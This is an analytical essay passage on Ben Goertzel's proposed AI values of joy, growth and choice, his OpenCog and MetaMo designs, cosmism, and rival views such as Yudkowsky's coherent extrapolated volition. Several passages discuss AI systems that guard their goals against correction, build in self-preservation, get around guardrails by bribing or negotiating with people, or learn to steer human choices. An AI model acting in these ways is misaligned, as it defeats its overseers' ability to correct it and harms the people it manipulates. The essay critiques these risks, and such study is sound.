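Years later, Goertzel returned to a similar scenario, the "paperclip maximizer". In this thought experiment, which he credited to Yudkowsky, a superhuman AI's only goal is to cover the universe with paperclips. In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel replied that a truly open-ended intelligence would not pursue this goal, because achieving it would destroy the AI as an individual. He did not call a paperclip maximizer impossible, but said it would be better to think of it as a runaway physical process, like an atom bomb, than as a general intelligence. That may be a reasonable way to use the word "intelligence", but the machine would be just as dangerous to people whatever it was called.

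In the 2004 essay, Goertzel wrote that if research suggested that self-modifying AIs were likely to turn into megalomaniacs, he wanted people to build the cautious AI Big Brother instead.

### Putting the values into a machine

Goertzel wanted to instil the values through both upbringing and design. He imagined teachers raising a "baby" AI much like a child, interacting with it, setting it an example and scolding it when it behaved badly. Unlike parents, they would also spend much of their time studying the inside of its mind and altering it. Programmers might also write some ethical principles directly into the system.

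Goertzel thought it impossible to bring up a baby mind on abstractions alone, so its teachers would also have to teach it one or more specific ethical systems that agreed with the abstract principle. On SL4, he had written that before an AI launched a Singularity, it should be thoroughly grounded in the principle of Joyous Growth, then learn to evaluate ethical systems by that principle, and finally receive one system to start from, which could be Friendly AI. He did not expect the AI to keep that system permanently, and learning to evaluate ethical systems would let it choose a replacement sensibly. If he was wrong about how well the principle would last, this skill would make matters worse, because the AI would be judging replacements by a principle that had changed.

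His plan for the design was more unusual. He wanted the architecture of the AI to embody the principle so completely that following any other would seem profoundly unnatural to the system. Goertzel thought he could do this in Novamente, where joy, growth and choice would be explicit goals and would also shape the routine processes of thought. For instance, the process that formed new concepts could receive a reward for concepts that

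- contained a lot of new pattern compared with the concepts the system already had, which stood for growth
- tended to produce positive affect, meaning a pleasant state, when the system thought about them, which stood for joy.

The same reward could steer the system's logical reasoning towards surprising conclusions and those it associated with its own happiness. Goertzel considered it almost absurd to try this with a rule like "Be nice to humans", because nothing in forming concepts or drawing inferences corresponds to being nice to humans. He was probably right. He counted this in favour of abstract values, although one could equally see it as a limit on what this method can teach.

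Goertzel regarded the value of choice as built into Novamente's architecture, because each of its semi-autonomous agents could make its own choices within constraints that the whole system imposed.

The agents' freedom does not seem to give the program a reason to respect people's choices. That freedom is a way of producing intelligence, and it lasts only while it is useful to the system and stays within the system's limits. A company can let its teams run themselves and still treat its customers badly. Human brain cells also work without a central commander, yet some people become tyrants. The rewards for growth and joy have the same fault. They measure how new a concept is to the system and how pleasant the system finds it, and both could keep rising while everyone outside the machine was miserable.

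Goertzel could fairly reply that he never relied on the architecture alone, since the AI would also have choice as an explicit goal and teachers to explain what it meant. A mind made of partly independent components might also more easily understand that other beings have wills of their own, but it could understand this without caring what they want. The motive to care would have to come from the explicit goal and the teaching. The architecture would reinforce that motive only if the AI generalised from its own components to people, which Goertzel gave no reason to expect.

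### The Universal Mind Simulator

Goertzel had one proposal that did direct the AI's attention outwards. He asked whether an AI would have enough information to spread joy and growth through the universe, and suggested a "Universal Mind Simulator", which he had described in another essay that year. This was an AI with sub-units that would study and simulate the actions of other minds. On SL4 he had said that it might give an AI an intuitive sense of how much growth and positive experience existed elsewhere. He thought it should be possible to configure Novamente this way, though the basic design did not require it.

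He contrasted the simulator with another of his ideas, a "global brain" that would combine the thoughts of everybody on Earth into a larger mind. The simulator would keep minds separate and study each as an individual, which suits the value of choice better. Goertzel believed that an AI with such a structure would be implicitly oriented towards respecting all minds, not merely told to. He found this version of AI Buddha more appealing than AI Big Brother, and also riskier.

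The simulator meets a real need, because an AI cannot help people live as they choose unless it knows something about what they want. But an AI that could predict people's choices accurately could also learn how to steer them. The simulator would therefore make an AI much better at respecting choice if it already valued choice, and much more dangerous if it did not.

### From Novamente to OpenCog

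In *The Hidden Pattern*, a book on the philosophy of mind, Goertzel (2006) named freedom, joy and growth as the three primary values he had chosen for himself. "Freedom" had replaced "choice". He acknowledged that he could define these values only relative to the patterns of human culture and thought in his own mind. This makes it harder to assess whether they would survive in a very different kind of mind, because the AI would have to keep the words but replace the human patterns that defined them.

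Novamente's successor was OpenCog, an open-source project. In *Goertzel CV May 2021*, Goertzel described himself as its leader. OpenCog handled goals differently from the 2004 plan. In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel explained that OpenCog could store its reward function, the measure of success that guides its behaviour, as ordinary content of the mind, which the system could revise by thinking. He now regarded wiring assumptions about reward deep into a program as a mark of closed-ended intelligence. In Novamente he had wanted to build the values into the system's workings until no other principle would feel natural, a protection that a revisable reward function lacks.

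That essay also drew on the work of David Weinbaum, a theorist known as Weaver, who held that an open-ended intelligence has two basic drives. Individuation is the drive to survive and remain a distinct individual. Self-transcendence is the drive to grow into something fundamentally new, which the earlier self may barely understand. Goertzel added that generally no one can predict which goals such a system will seem to pursue after it transforms itself. This is hard to reconcile with his expectation in 2004 that three named values would probably survive.

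Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) introduced Hyperon, a new version of OpenCog, in *OpenCog Hyperon*. They redesigned and rewrote most of the software but followed similar conceptual and cognitive principles.

By the end of 2024 Goertzel was focusing on how an AI's goals change, whatever those goals are. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) proposed "metagoals", which are goals about managing one's goals. One kind would keep an AI's top-level goals steady, and the other would let them change only gradually. He rejected the usual alternatives of fixed code and "guardrails" because he thought the adaptable parts of a system would find ways around the fixed parts. He also thought an AI could ask, bribe or negotiate with people or other AIs to change its "unchangeable" components. These reasons apply equally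 to a fixed instruction to maximise joy and a fixed instruction to protect humans, so they do not favour abstract values over rules.

### MetaMo and the designs of 2025 and 2026

Goertzel's recent designs replace the three values with individuation and self-transcendence. He and a colleague presented one of these designs, a motivational framework called MetaMo, at a conference on AGI in 2025. Its developers have since begun implementing a version in code, and *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, a page on the Hyperon project's forum, introduces that version to contributors.

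Goertzel proposed a related scheme in *Evolving Deeply Ethical and Joyously Conscious AGI systems*, which arranges motivation along two axes. One runs from individuation to self-transcendence, and the other from acceptance of how things are to compassion, the urge to improve them. Combining the axes gives four perspectives, and the AI prefers actions on which these agree. Respect for autonomy belongs to the perspective that combines individuation with acceptance, so choice has become a feature of one perspective, while compassion helps define one of the two axes.

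Goertzel still hoped that good behaviour would come from a system's inner workings. He argued that an AI whose four perspectives were in harmony would not want to manipulate people, so it would not need elaborate rules against doing so. One of his test cases concerns David, whose husband Carl plans to enhance his own mind radically. Carl points out that practically nobody who has done this regrets it. David finds the argument both persuasive and coercive, because he cannot judge from his present point of view what he would want afterwards. An AI companion following the scheme would keep the evidence for and against enhancement separate instead of averaging the two into uncertainty. This describes David's problem well, but it does not settle whether the AI should respect the preferences he has now or the ones he would have later. Goertzel described the work as early-stage, with toy simulations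 that fall far short of an AGI.

MetaMo has been applied in most detail to conversational AI agents. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) placed two "overgoals", individuation and transcendence, above an agent's ordinary goals. It sketched two example agents, a meditation guide and a research assistant. The guide's ordinary goals are nurturing, affinity with the student, clarity, competence, legitimacy and aesthetic coherence. The research assistant gives more weight to competence, curiosity and reducing uncertainty.

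Neither list includes joy, growth and choice as a set. Transcendence is close to growth because it covers exploration and adaptive development. No goal is specifically about joy, although the guide tries to reduce the student's suffering, and a setting called valence, which runs from pleasure to pain, affects how an agent thinks. Nothing corresponds directly to the user's choice, and the closest match is legitimacy, which stands for ethical and safety boundaries.

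The designers have also replaced the instruction to maximise with one to keep each of the agent's needs within an acceptable range, much as a body regulates its temperature. This removes one danger of the 2004 principle, because an agent that has had enough of something stops pursuing it. But individuation puts self-preservation at the top of the design, whereas in 2002 Goertzel thought a mature AGI might do without built-in self-regard. Mikeda and Goertzel include respect for safety limits in their definition of individuation, but an AI with a built-in drive to preserve itself starts closer to the megalomaniac's basin than one without it.

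The agent still chooses actions by a weighted sum of their scores on each goal. To score an action on one goal, it combines the considerations in favour and then reduces the result for each objection, so a full-strength objection brings that goal's score to zero. Mikeda and Goertzel say this gives strong objections, especially about legitimacy or safety, a veto-like force.

Their formula makes the veto weaker than it sounds, because an objection under one goal cancels only that goal's contribution. Suppose curiosity and legitimacy are the only goals and have equal weight. A risky action that scores 0.9 for curiosity and, because of a total objection, 0 for legitimacy gets 0.45 overall. A harmless action that scores 0.4 on both gets 0.40, so the agent prefers the risky one. The objection works as a true veto only if the designers enter it under every goal. As with choice in Voluntary Joyous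 Growth, people's protection depends on how somebody sets up the sum.

Mikeda and Goertzel presented the architecture as a synthesis of ideas that they had only partly formalised, not as a complete working system. They listed the representation of values and legitimacy among the parts that still needed work.

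## The place of the values in Goertzel's cosmism

Goertzel chose joy, growth and choice over other abstract values because he thought these three suit the way the universe works. He first argued this in the 2004 essay. Over the next seven years he made the values central to a general philosophy, cosmism, and redefined all three.

### What the universe does

Jef Allbright, the SL4 member who had proposed growth as a value, pointed out that the universe itself grows, as though growth were its unspoken ethics. Goertzel took this up in the 2004 essay and restated it in terms of attractors. New patterns give rise to more new patterns, so a universe that has begun to produce them will probably carry on "for quite a while", which makes growth an attractor for the universe as a whole. He thought growth was also a universal attractor in his usual sense, because it is common in the smaller systems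 within the universe.

The history of the Earth fits this description well. Nonliving chemicals gave rise to cells, cells to animals, and one kind of animal to languages and mathematics. The rest of the universe fits it less well, since most of space is nearly empty and physicists generally expect the stars to burn out in the very distant future. Goertzel did not claim that growth would last forever, so this does not refute him, but it suggests that growth is a feature of certain places and periods more than of the universe as a whole.

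Goertzel extended the argument to choice and joy through evolution. Creatures with strong wills emerged from creatures with weaker ones, survived because of their will, and produced more creatures like themselves, which he took as evidence for choice. For joy, he asked readers to suppose that humans have a greater and deeper capacity for it than rocks, trilobites or pigs. If so, evolution has moved towards joy, and joyful creatures produce more of their kind.

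The extensions to joy and choice are both weaker than the argument about growth. Evolution also produced grief, dread and chronic pain, and an animal that can enjoy more can probably suffer more. By the same reasoning, suffering would be an attractor too. Evolution may favour creatures with strong wills, but these often survive by overriding the wills of others. The value of choice requires an AI to respect other beings' decisions, but Goertzel's evidence concerns only the existence of beings that make decisions.

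It was also uncertain whether evolution would still matter once superhuman AI existed. Six weeks before the essay, Yudkowsky had argued about this on SL4 with another member, Perry Metzger. Yudkowsky thought noticeable natural selection requires not only limited resources but also frequent deaths, competitors that differ in ways they pass on, a link between those differences and reproductive success, and many generations. He added that intelligence improves things far faster than selection does. Metzger replied that slight advantages compound, and that companies and investment strategies evolve without genes. He expected intelligent beings to design their descendants, but thought competition for resources would still determine which designs lasted.

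Metzger's reply is persuasive if there are many AIs, but a single AI with no rivals would not face this kind of pressure. Even among many AIs, competition would favor the designs that were best at competing, and these need not be joyful or willing to let others choose.

Goertzel concluded from his argument about the universe that, all else equal, abstract principles are "better if they're more harmonious with the intrinsic nature of the universe", meaning the attractors that guide it. He considered adding this condition to Smigrodzki's rule about acceptance, but thought it might be redundant, because he believed minds with wills of their own would accept harmonious principles more widely and for longer anyway.

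Friendly AI fares poorly under this rule. Goertzel thought it contradicted a key feature of the universe, that the old gives way to the new when its time has come. He expected critics to reply that there is something noble in defying nature, and that technology does little else. He answered that technology defies nature only locally. A machine may violate biological nature, but it comes from the same general tendency that produced life from chemicals.

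The rule is very flexible because it distinguishes between local and global patterns. Someone who wants to protect humanity could call the replacement of old species the local pattern and the persistence of strong wills, which Goertzel himself had observed, the global one. He offered no method for deciding which patterns are global.

### Cosmism

In mid-2009 Goertzel set out to write a few pages of notes on advanced technology and what it would mean for people's understanding of themselves and the world. He wrote most of a book in a few 18-hour days, posted it as a series of blog entries, and revised it over the following months. In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel (2010) defined cosmism as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos "in its inner, outer and social aspects". By "practical philosophy" he meant a worldview and a set of values that also help people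 decide how to live.

A cosmist in his sense

- pursues joy, growth and freedom for all beings, including himself or herself
- keeps trying to understand the universe better, from a variety of perspectives
- treats every idea, belief and habit as open to revision.

Goertzel traced the theme to his childhood, when he read science fiction alongside Asian history and a textbook on the life of Buddha. It seemed to him that novelists and sages were both trying to get beyond ordinary human reality. He chose the name "cosmism" for lack of a better one. "Transhumanism" and "posthumanism" put humanity at the centre, "Singularitarianism" committed him to one kind of future, and "futurism" was too broad.

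In the blog chapter *What Is Cosmism?*, Goertzel attributed the word "cosmism" to the Russian Cosmists of the mid-1800s. That date is rather early, since Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the rocket pioneer he named as the most famous of them, was born in 1857. Tsiolkovsky believed that colonising space would perfect the human race and make it immortal, and that even atoms were in some sense alive. Another Russian Cosmist, the librarian Nikolai Fedorov, hoped that science would bring the dead back to life.

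Goertzel said he was largely ignoring the particulars of these earlier uses, but several of the Russian ideas reappear in his version. The first principle on his list is panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of awareness. He also included ten "Cosmist convictions", adapted from a list by the futurist Giulio Prisco. They predict that intelligent life will spread to the stars and eventually resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future".

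He also mentioned a more recent cosmist, his friend the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. De Garis used the word for people who favour building enormously powerful AI because they consider the fate of one species on one planet insignificant beside that of the universe. Goertzel called this usage generally harmonious with his own, though not identical. Critics of cosmism have since objected to its attitude to human extinction. On this point the ten convictions differ from de Garis's view, because they include the prediction that some people will remain human and have many more options than before.

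The ninth conviction is that new ethical systems will emerge. Their principles will include spreading joy, growth and freedom through the universe, along with others that nobody can yet imagine. Prisco explained that "will" in his list expresses an intention, not a prediction that something is bound to happen. The convictions describe what a group of people intend to bring about, whereas Goertzel's 2004 account of the values relied on a tendency in the universe.

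### Values for people

In 2004 Goertzel proposed the values mainly as goals for a superhuman AI, but five years later, in his cosmism, he used them to describe how people should live. His earliest definition of cosmism mentioned only living "in a positive way", and he added joy, growth and freedom to explain what "positive" meant. In the blog chapter *Joy, Growth and Choice*, he concluded that people live positively when their lives promote and embody all three throughout the universe.

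Someone deciding whether to start a school, for example, could ask whether it would bring people together, develop abilities they already had, and leave them free to make up their own minds. The three values work reasonably well as reminders of this kind. A person who follows them already has sympathies, habits and a conscience, and can hardly ever replace one population with another. An AI that maximises the same values may have none of those restraints, so the values' success as a guide to living is not much evidence that they would be safe goals for a machine.

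Goertzel admitted in the manifesto that nobody can prove cosmism correct, and he thought that people could only adopt it or not. In 2004 he had bet that the three values would outlast the Transcension, but in the manifesto he conceded that cosmism might seem about as silly as all the other "legacy human" philosophies once people became advanced enough. He doubted that he would mourn it, and hoped it would "nurse us through the transition".

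### The definitions of 2009

In 2009 Goertzel defined growth and joy more narrowly than he had in 2004.

Goertzel still defined growth as the creation of new patterns, but he now required them to come out of old ones by expanding and improving them, so a stream of unrelated novelties does not count. This partly answers Philip Sutton's objection about preserving what already exists. If a developer cleared an old forest and built a casino, the site might become more complex, but the casino would not have grown out of the forest. The same condition makes it harder to count the replacement of humans by unrelated minds as growth, though it does not rule out replacement by minds that developed from human ones.

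Goertzel redefined joy as "the feeling of increasing unity, togetherness, order". By this definition, the universal orgasm no longer counts as joy, because nothing becomes more united in a single unchanging state of ecstasy. He would therefore not have needed the value of growth to exclude it.

The definition has drawbacks as well. People often feel joy when they escape something, such as a controlling family or a stifling town, and so become less united with it. The definition also implies that joy must stop once everything is united, since unity can't increase any further. A mind trying to maximise joy in this sense would have a reason to merge other minds together.

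Goertzel called choice the most complicated of the three values and the only one that implies that individual minds exist. He thought that a cosmos without individuals could still contain growth and joy. This makes sense only if joy does not need an individual to feel it, which his panpsychism allows because it attributes some awareness to everything. A reader who rejects panpsychism will find joy without individuals hard to understand.

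Goertzel allowed the individuals to regard their choices realistically, as products of what was going on inside and around them, provided that they still had intentions of their own. He did not require a mysterious, all-powerful free will. In 2004 he had derived compassion from the other values, but in 2009 he defined it as valuing joy, growth and choice beyond the boundaries of one's own mind, body or self. This is an improvement, since compassion no longer depends on whether other people are useful.

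### The definitions of 2011

Goertzel returned to the subject on his main blog in *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)* (2011). He had been recommending the three values for seven years but admitted that he "never had a really crisp philosophical explanation of why these three", and he thought he had now found one.

Goertzel explains growth and choice using two distinctions, between the possible and the actual and between the present and the future. Growth turns present possibility into future actuality, as when a seed develops into the plant whose form was already implicit in it. Choice turns future possibility into present actuality. The plant could develop in many ways, and the interaction between the seed and its surroundings determines which one happens.

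Goertzel's definitions of growth and choice both lead from the possible to the actual, and only "present" and "future" change places. The definitions are therefore not strict opposites, although they look like mirror images. A true reverse of growth would turn something actual back into a mere possibility. Goertzel's account of how the two values work together is easier to follow than their symmetry. Growth without choice could produce an indiscriminate flourishing of everything, and choice prunes the results so that interesting structures remain.

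Goertzel did not fit joy into this scheme. "Joy just is", he wrote, and he compared it to the Buddhist idea of Suchness, roughly the way things are before anyone describes them. He also associated joy with turning possibilities into actualities and vice versa. His explanation for the three values therefore covers at most growth and choice.

Goertzel considered adding a fourth value, Self, and then a more basic one, Reflection, which he defined as the appearance of the whole within the part. A person's self-image is a rough example. He decided that growth made both unnecessary, because reflection is such a powerful tool for growth that a growing universe would develop it anyway, and would not later stop having selves, since that would be shrinkage. This is a reason for a universe to contain selves of some kind, but not to keep any particular self, since growth can continue if new selves replace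 the old ones.

The 2011 scheme also drops the 2009 requirement that choice involve individual minds with intentions. In the new example, the choosing happens between a seed and its environment. Goertzel treated human free will as one special case, choice within a self. As a goal for an AI, choice in this wider sense gives people little protection, because whenever the AI decided something on their behalf, it would also be making one of many possibilities actual.

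Growth has become equally broad. An exploding bomb and a spreading infection both make a potential real. Nearly every event makes one possibility real and excludes others, so the definitions cover change in general and cannot separate good changes from bad ones. Goertzel's search for something more fundamental than human psychology left him with values that exclude very little.

### From what happens to what is good

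Even if Goertzel were right that the universe tends towards joy, growth and choice, one could still ask why that makes them good. Hume noticed that writers on morals often move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without justifying the step. Parasitism is also widespread and persistent, but nobody concludes that people should promote it.

Goertzel was more careful than the writers Hume had in mind, because he claimed only that universal attractors in a sense "follow from the universe", not that they are logically correct. But he also held that reason cannot choose first principles, so his own rule about harmony is a nonrational choice, and a person who does not already care about harmony with the universe has no reason to adopt it.

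The rule is easier to defend as practical advice: if two principles seem equally good, it makes sense to choose the one more likely to last. Goertzel's phrase "all else equal" fits this reading. But he then needed a separate argument that joy, growth and choice are good, because the nature of the universe cannot show that they are.

Two of his cosmist principles make the appeal to the universe still harder to defend. The first is that it is often more useful to think of reality as many overlapping subjective realities than as a single objective one. If so, what the universe seems to be doing depends partly on who is looking. The second, which he called the Tendency to Take Habits, is that existing patterns tend to continue, much more than they would in a random universe. This looks like a tendency towards preservation, so by the rule about harmony it should count in favour of Sutton's value,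 which Goertzel had declined to include.

Goertzel had conceded that his values reflected American culture, which he contrasted with the cultures of Arabia, China and the Mbuti, a forest people of central Africa. Someone from a culture that values duty to ancestors might look at the same universe, notice how long its patterns last, and decide that its deepest principle is continuity.

He replied that America and culturally similar places were doing most of the work that would lead to a Transcension, and suggested that it might make sense for the cultures bringing it about to have the philosophies best suited to it. This may be partly right, if valuing progress and individual choice helps a society develop technology. But it shows only that these values are useful for reaching a Transcension. Minds that exist after it might need quite different values, and if another culture did most of the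 work, the same argument would support that culture's values.

### Can a very intelligent AI have a stupid goal?

Goertzel expected the universe's attractors to influence what AIs would come to want, which put him at odds with many AI risk researchers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of their position, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want.

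Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. An AI with enough of this skill could equally use it to cure diseases, make paperclips or count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

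He also considered whether the thesis would fail if there were objective moral facts that motivated everyone who fully understood them. He argued that it need not, because an AI could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty such understanding requires. Similarly, even if Goertzel's values of joy, growth and choice were in some sense the universe's own, a brilliant planner could fail to grasp this, or could recognise the universe's tendencies without caring about them.

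Goertzel had already debated the issue between January and March 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, then Executive Director of the Singularity Institute, the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky had co-founded. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, they discussed an AI whose goal was to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel agreed that the working definition of intelligence he used in his research, "achieving complex goals in complex environments", separates the goal from the ability to achieve it. But he felt that the Mickey Mouse goal was stupid in some further sense, because it was out of harmony with the cosmos.

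Muehlhauser replied that the goal was stupid only by Goertzel's standards, which would not matter to the machine. He added that "stupid" in this sense was not the opposite of "intelligent" as either of them had defined it, and that he did not know what being out of harmony with the cosmos was supposed to mean. Goertzel called this unfortunate and at first declined to explain. He predicted that within a century the smartest beings on Earth would have a rigorous account of intelligence that made Muehlhauser's point look like rubbish.

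In March he offered what he called a first rough attempt to explain what he meant by calling the goal of covering the universe with Mickey Mouses "out of sync with the Cosmos". He thought that a highly intelligent system that interacts flexibly with the universe and can change its top-level goals in the light of experience would be very unlikely to end up with that goal. On this view, whether a goal is stupid or sensible depends on the relationship between the system and everything around it, not on the system alone.

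He supported this by arguing that working everything out from explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so any real intelligence would probably rely partly on implicit processes that depend on its dealings with the world. Those processes might gradually shift it from some goals towards others. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument, but said Muehlhauser had none either for the possibility of a vastly intelligent machine with such an absurd goal.

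Goertzel's suggestion is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis concerns what is possible and he was describing how minds tend to develop. But an AI may have a good reason to resist that tendency. Bostrom pointed out that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it will usually try to stop them from changing. An AI built to want Mickey Mouses would therefore guard that goal, even if a freely developing mind would never have chosen it.

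Muehlhauser had made a similar point, citing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Goertzel answered that Omohundro's reasoning relied on evolution, and so applied only if many separate AIs competed for resources, which he doubted would happen. This answer does not work against Bostrom, whose reasoning applies to a single agent with no competitors. It also weakens the 2004 essay, in which Goertzel had used evolution as his evidence for joy and choice. If superhuman AIs will not compete, there is less reason to expect them to have the tendencies that competition produced in animals.

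Goertzel had a better reply in the same dialogue, though it doesn't involve the cosmos. When advocates at the Singularity Institute argued that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unfriendly to humans, he answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with a roughly human-like design and friendly-looking goals, raise it carefully and make it part of society. One reader of the dialogue thought this was the real disagreement, since people at the institute tended to picture an AI as a program, while Goertzel pictured something partly like a person. If he is right, the huge range of possible minds matters much less, but the AI's good behaviour depends on its designers and teachers, not on any pull from the universe.

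### Waser's argument from cooperation

Mark Waser, an AI theorist at the Digital Wisdom Institute, defended the idea of ethical attractors and was more specific about what draws minds toward them. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014), he doubted that the range of stable minds was nearly as large as Yudkowsky believed. He thought "evolutionary attractors" narrow it, and that the important one is cooperation.

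In earlier work, Waser argued that any AI with enough foresight will realise it cannot ignore everyone else for long, because sooner or later "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman, who both wrote on AI risk, objected that an AI might be too powerful for anyone else to threaten. Waser answered that many diverse minds do better than one immense mind, so sociability will eventually win even if nobody can threaten the AI.

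Waser's argument avoids the gap between "is" and "ought" more successfully than Goertzel's does. Other minds are useful for almost any purpose, so an AI has a reason to cooperate whatever it wants, and Waser did not need to claim that cooperation is good because the universe favours it. But, like Goertzel's derivation of compassion, his argument gives an AI no reason to cooperate with minds it has no use for. It also does not show that an AI would value joy, growth or anybody's freedom to choose.

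Waser recognized that AIs might become sociable too late. Experts disagreed about whether sociability would win, so he reasoned that an immature AI with badly designed purposes might also fail to see that it would, and could behave like a sociopath for long enough to do serious harm. He therefore wanted designers to give AIs moral emotions, comparable to human guilt and shame, that could overrule the AIs' calculations and that the AIs could not rewrite.

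## The rival view that AI should start from human values

Yudkowsky thought an AI could learn what is good for people only from people, and he did not expect it to absorb good values from the universe. He thought its programmers should build it to learn from people instead of giving it a list of principles. He set out one version of this view in 2001 and another in May 2004, three months after Goertzel's essay. The later version answers some of Goertzel's criticisms.

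### An AI that can correct its makers

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly" to describe how an AI behaves, so a Friendly AI doesn't need a copy of the human instinct for friendship. Its good behaviour must not depend on limited intelligence or false beliefs, because an AI that kept improving itself would outgrow both.

Yudkowsky's short summary for human readers was "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He did not think it would make sense to a young AI, because human readers fill in a great deal without noticing. For example, every reader would know that it was unfriendly for an AI to turn the whole solar system into a computer, killing everyone, in order to prove a mathematical conjecture. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to acquire the complicated knowledge behind such judgements.

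Yudkowsky also thought that moral disputes can depend on facts. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer. A Friendly AI in charge of the traffic would find out and direct the cars accordingly. He invented the planet because he could not think of any interesting real issue that people had argued purely over facts.

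Yudkowsky thought the AI should also be able to cope with its makers' mistakes. Ideally, it would do the right thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was. If somebody later wrote a better book based on an utterly different philosophy, the AI would redesign itself to match. He was describing a perfect AI, before any engineering compromises.

An AI that guards its present goals, as Bostrom later predicted AIs would, has no reason to correct them. In a mailing-list post of February 2002, Yudkowsky worried that such goals would be permanently stable even if people found them "boring and stupid and wrong". He proposed that the AI treat its current goals as a fallible approximation of what they refer to, so that evidence of an error would give it a reason to revise them. Yudkowsky feared that bad values would never change, as well as sharing Goertzel's fear that an AI's values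 would drift as it rewrote itself.

The two men also differed over how quickly AI would improve. In 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel seemed to be thinking of an AI that would grow more intelligent slowly and work within a human economy. He hoped to persuade Goertzel that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least worth overdesigning for. If an AI improves very quickly, people may not have time to correct it when it behaves badly, as they could with a slower one.

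### Why he would not write a list

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) mocked researchers who thought "Four Great Moral Principles" were all an AI needed. He did not name Goertzel, but most of his objections apply to Goertzel's three principles.

The first problem is that a short list leaves things out. Yudkowsky imagined human wants as a sum of 245 components and supposed that programmers gave an AI rough copies of the first ten. The AI would pursue those ten and disregard the rest. His example was *With Folded Hands*, Jack Williamson's earlier story about the robots of *The Humanoids*. Yudkowsky used the robots to illustrate the danger of relying on a list at all, while Goertzel used them to show why choice belonged on his.

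A list of moral maxims also relies on the reader already having human emotions, and people who write maxims for machines tend to overlook how much those emotions contribute. Yudkowsky thought that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

Most important, the people who write the list may be wrong. Slavery once seemed normal to those who practised it, and Yudkowsky thought some ordinary practice of his own time, perhaps keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school, might look just as terrible later. He complained that nobody proposing principles for AI had provided a way out in case the principles were mistaken.

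Goertzel wanted experiments before anyone committed to his plan, and he expected joy, growth and choice to take on new meanings after the Transcension. But his AI would judge every ethical system by those three values. If one of them was a mistake, or if a fourth was missing, the AI would have no higher standard for discovering the error.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's alternative starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this distinction to the whole human race.

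An AI following the proposal would go through roughly these steps:

1. It models the minds of the people now alive, in as much detail as it needs.
2. It estimates what they would want if they "knew more", "thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together".
3. It works out how far to trust each estimate.
4. It looks for wishes on which these improved versions of people strongly agree.
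5. It acts on those wishes, including any wish to replace the whole procedure with something else.

The second step contains the idea of humaneness. Yudkowsky's example is a man who decides to kill Steve and claims that he is protecting others. The AI examines his mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, he would be horrified by his earlier decision. The AI therefore uses the man's own standard, not its programmers', when it does not count the murder as part of his volition.

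Yudkowsky proposed three provisional measures for the third step. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are. "Muddle" is how much they contradict one another, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wishes to his present self. At a short distance he would readily agree with them, at a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find them incomprehensible.

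In the fourth step, agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted objections to count for more than positive instructions. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should not urge everyone to eat it, but it probably should stop people from destroying the world's cheesecakes.

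Yudkowsky revised the theory while he was still writing it, deciding within two days that these rules about influence might not belong in the starting procedure because they could make that procedure too hard to replace. He described CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting point for asking humanity what it wants. The answer might be a constitution or no AI at all. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI was supposed to stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

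On SL4 in June, list member Michael Roy Ames suggested that the collective volition was information for the AI to use. Yudkowsky replied that the AI "defines itself as an approximation to collective volition". In 2002 he had described the AI's goals as an approximation, and he now said what they approximated.

### Goertzel's objections to humaneness

The February essay could not take account of any of this. Yudkowsky had told Goertzel by email that an earlier draft did not do justice to his theory, Friendly AI. Their later conversations helped, but Goertzel was still not certain that he fully "got" it. He therefore criticised a theory he had constructed himself, "Humane AI", and warned that his objections might have answers within Friendly AI that he did not understand. Humane AI accepts an ethical system to the extent that the system agrees with humaneness. Goertzel suggested measuring this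 by how good the system would seem to people, on average, after careful thought and discussion.

Goertzel's first complaint was that humaneness may not be a well-defined idea. There are many ways to add up people's wishes, and they may give different results, so somebody has to choose among them. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has the same problem. He was willing to let the AI try more than one plausible definition of what humanity "wants", provided that it searched a small number of options and looked only for agreement. He conceded that different starting points might lead to different final results, each best by its own standard, and accepted this "as long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live".

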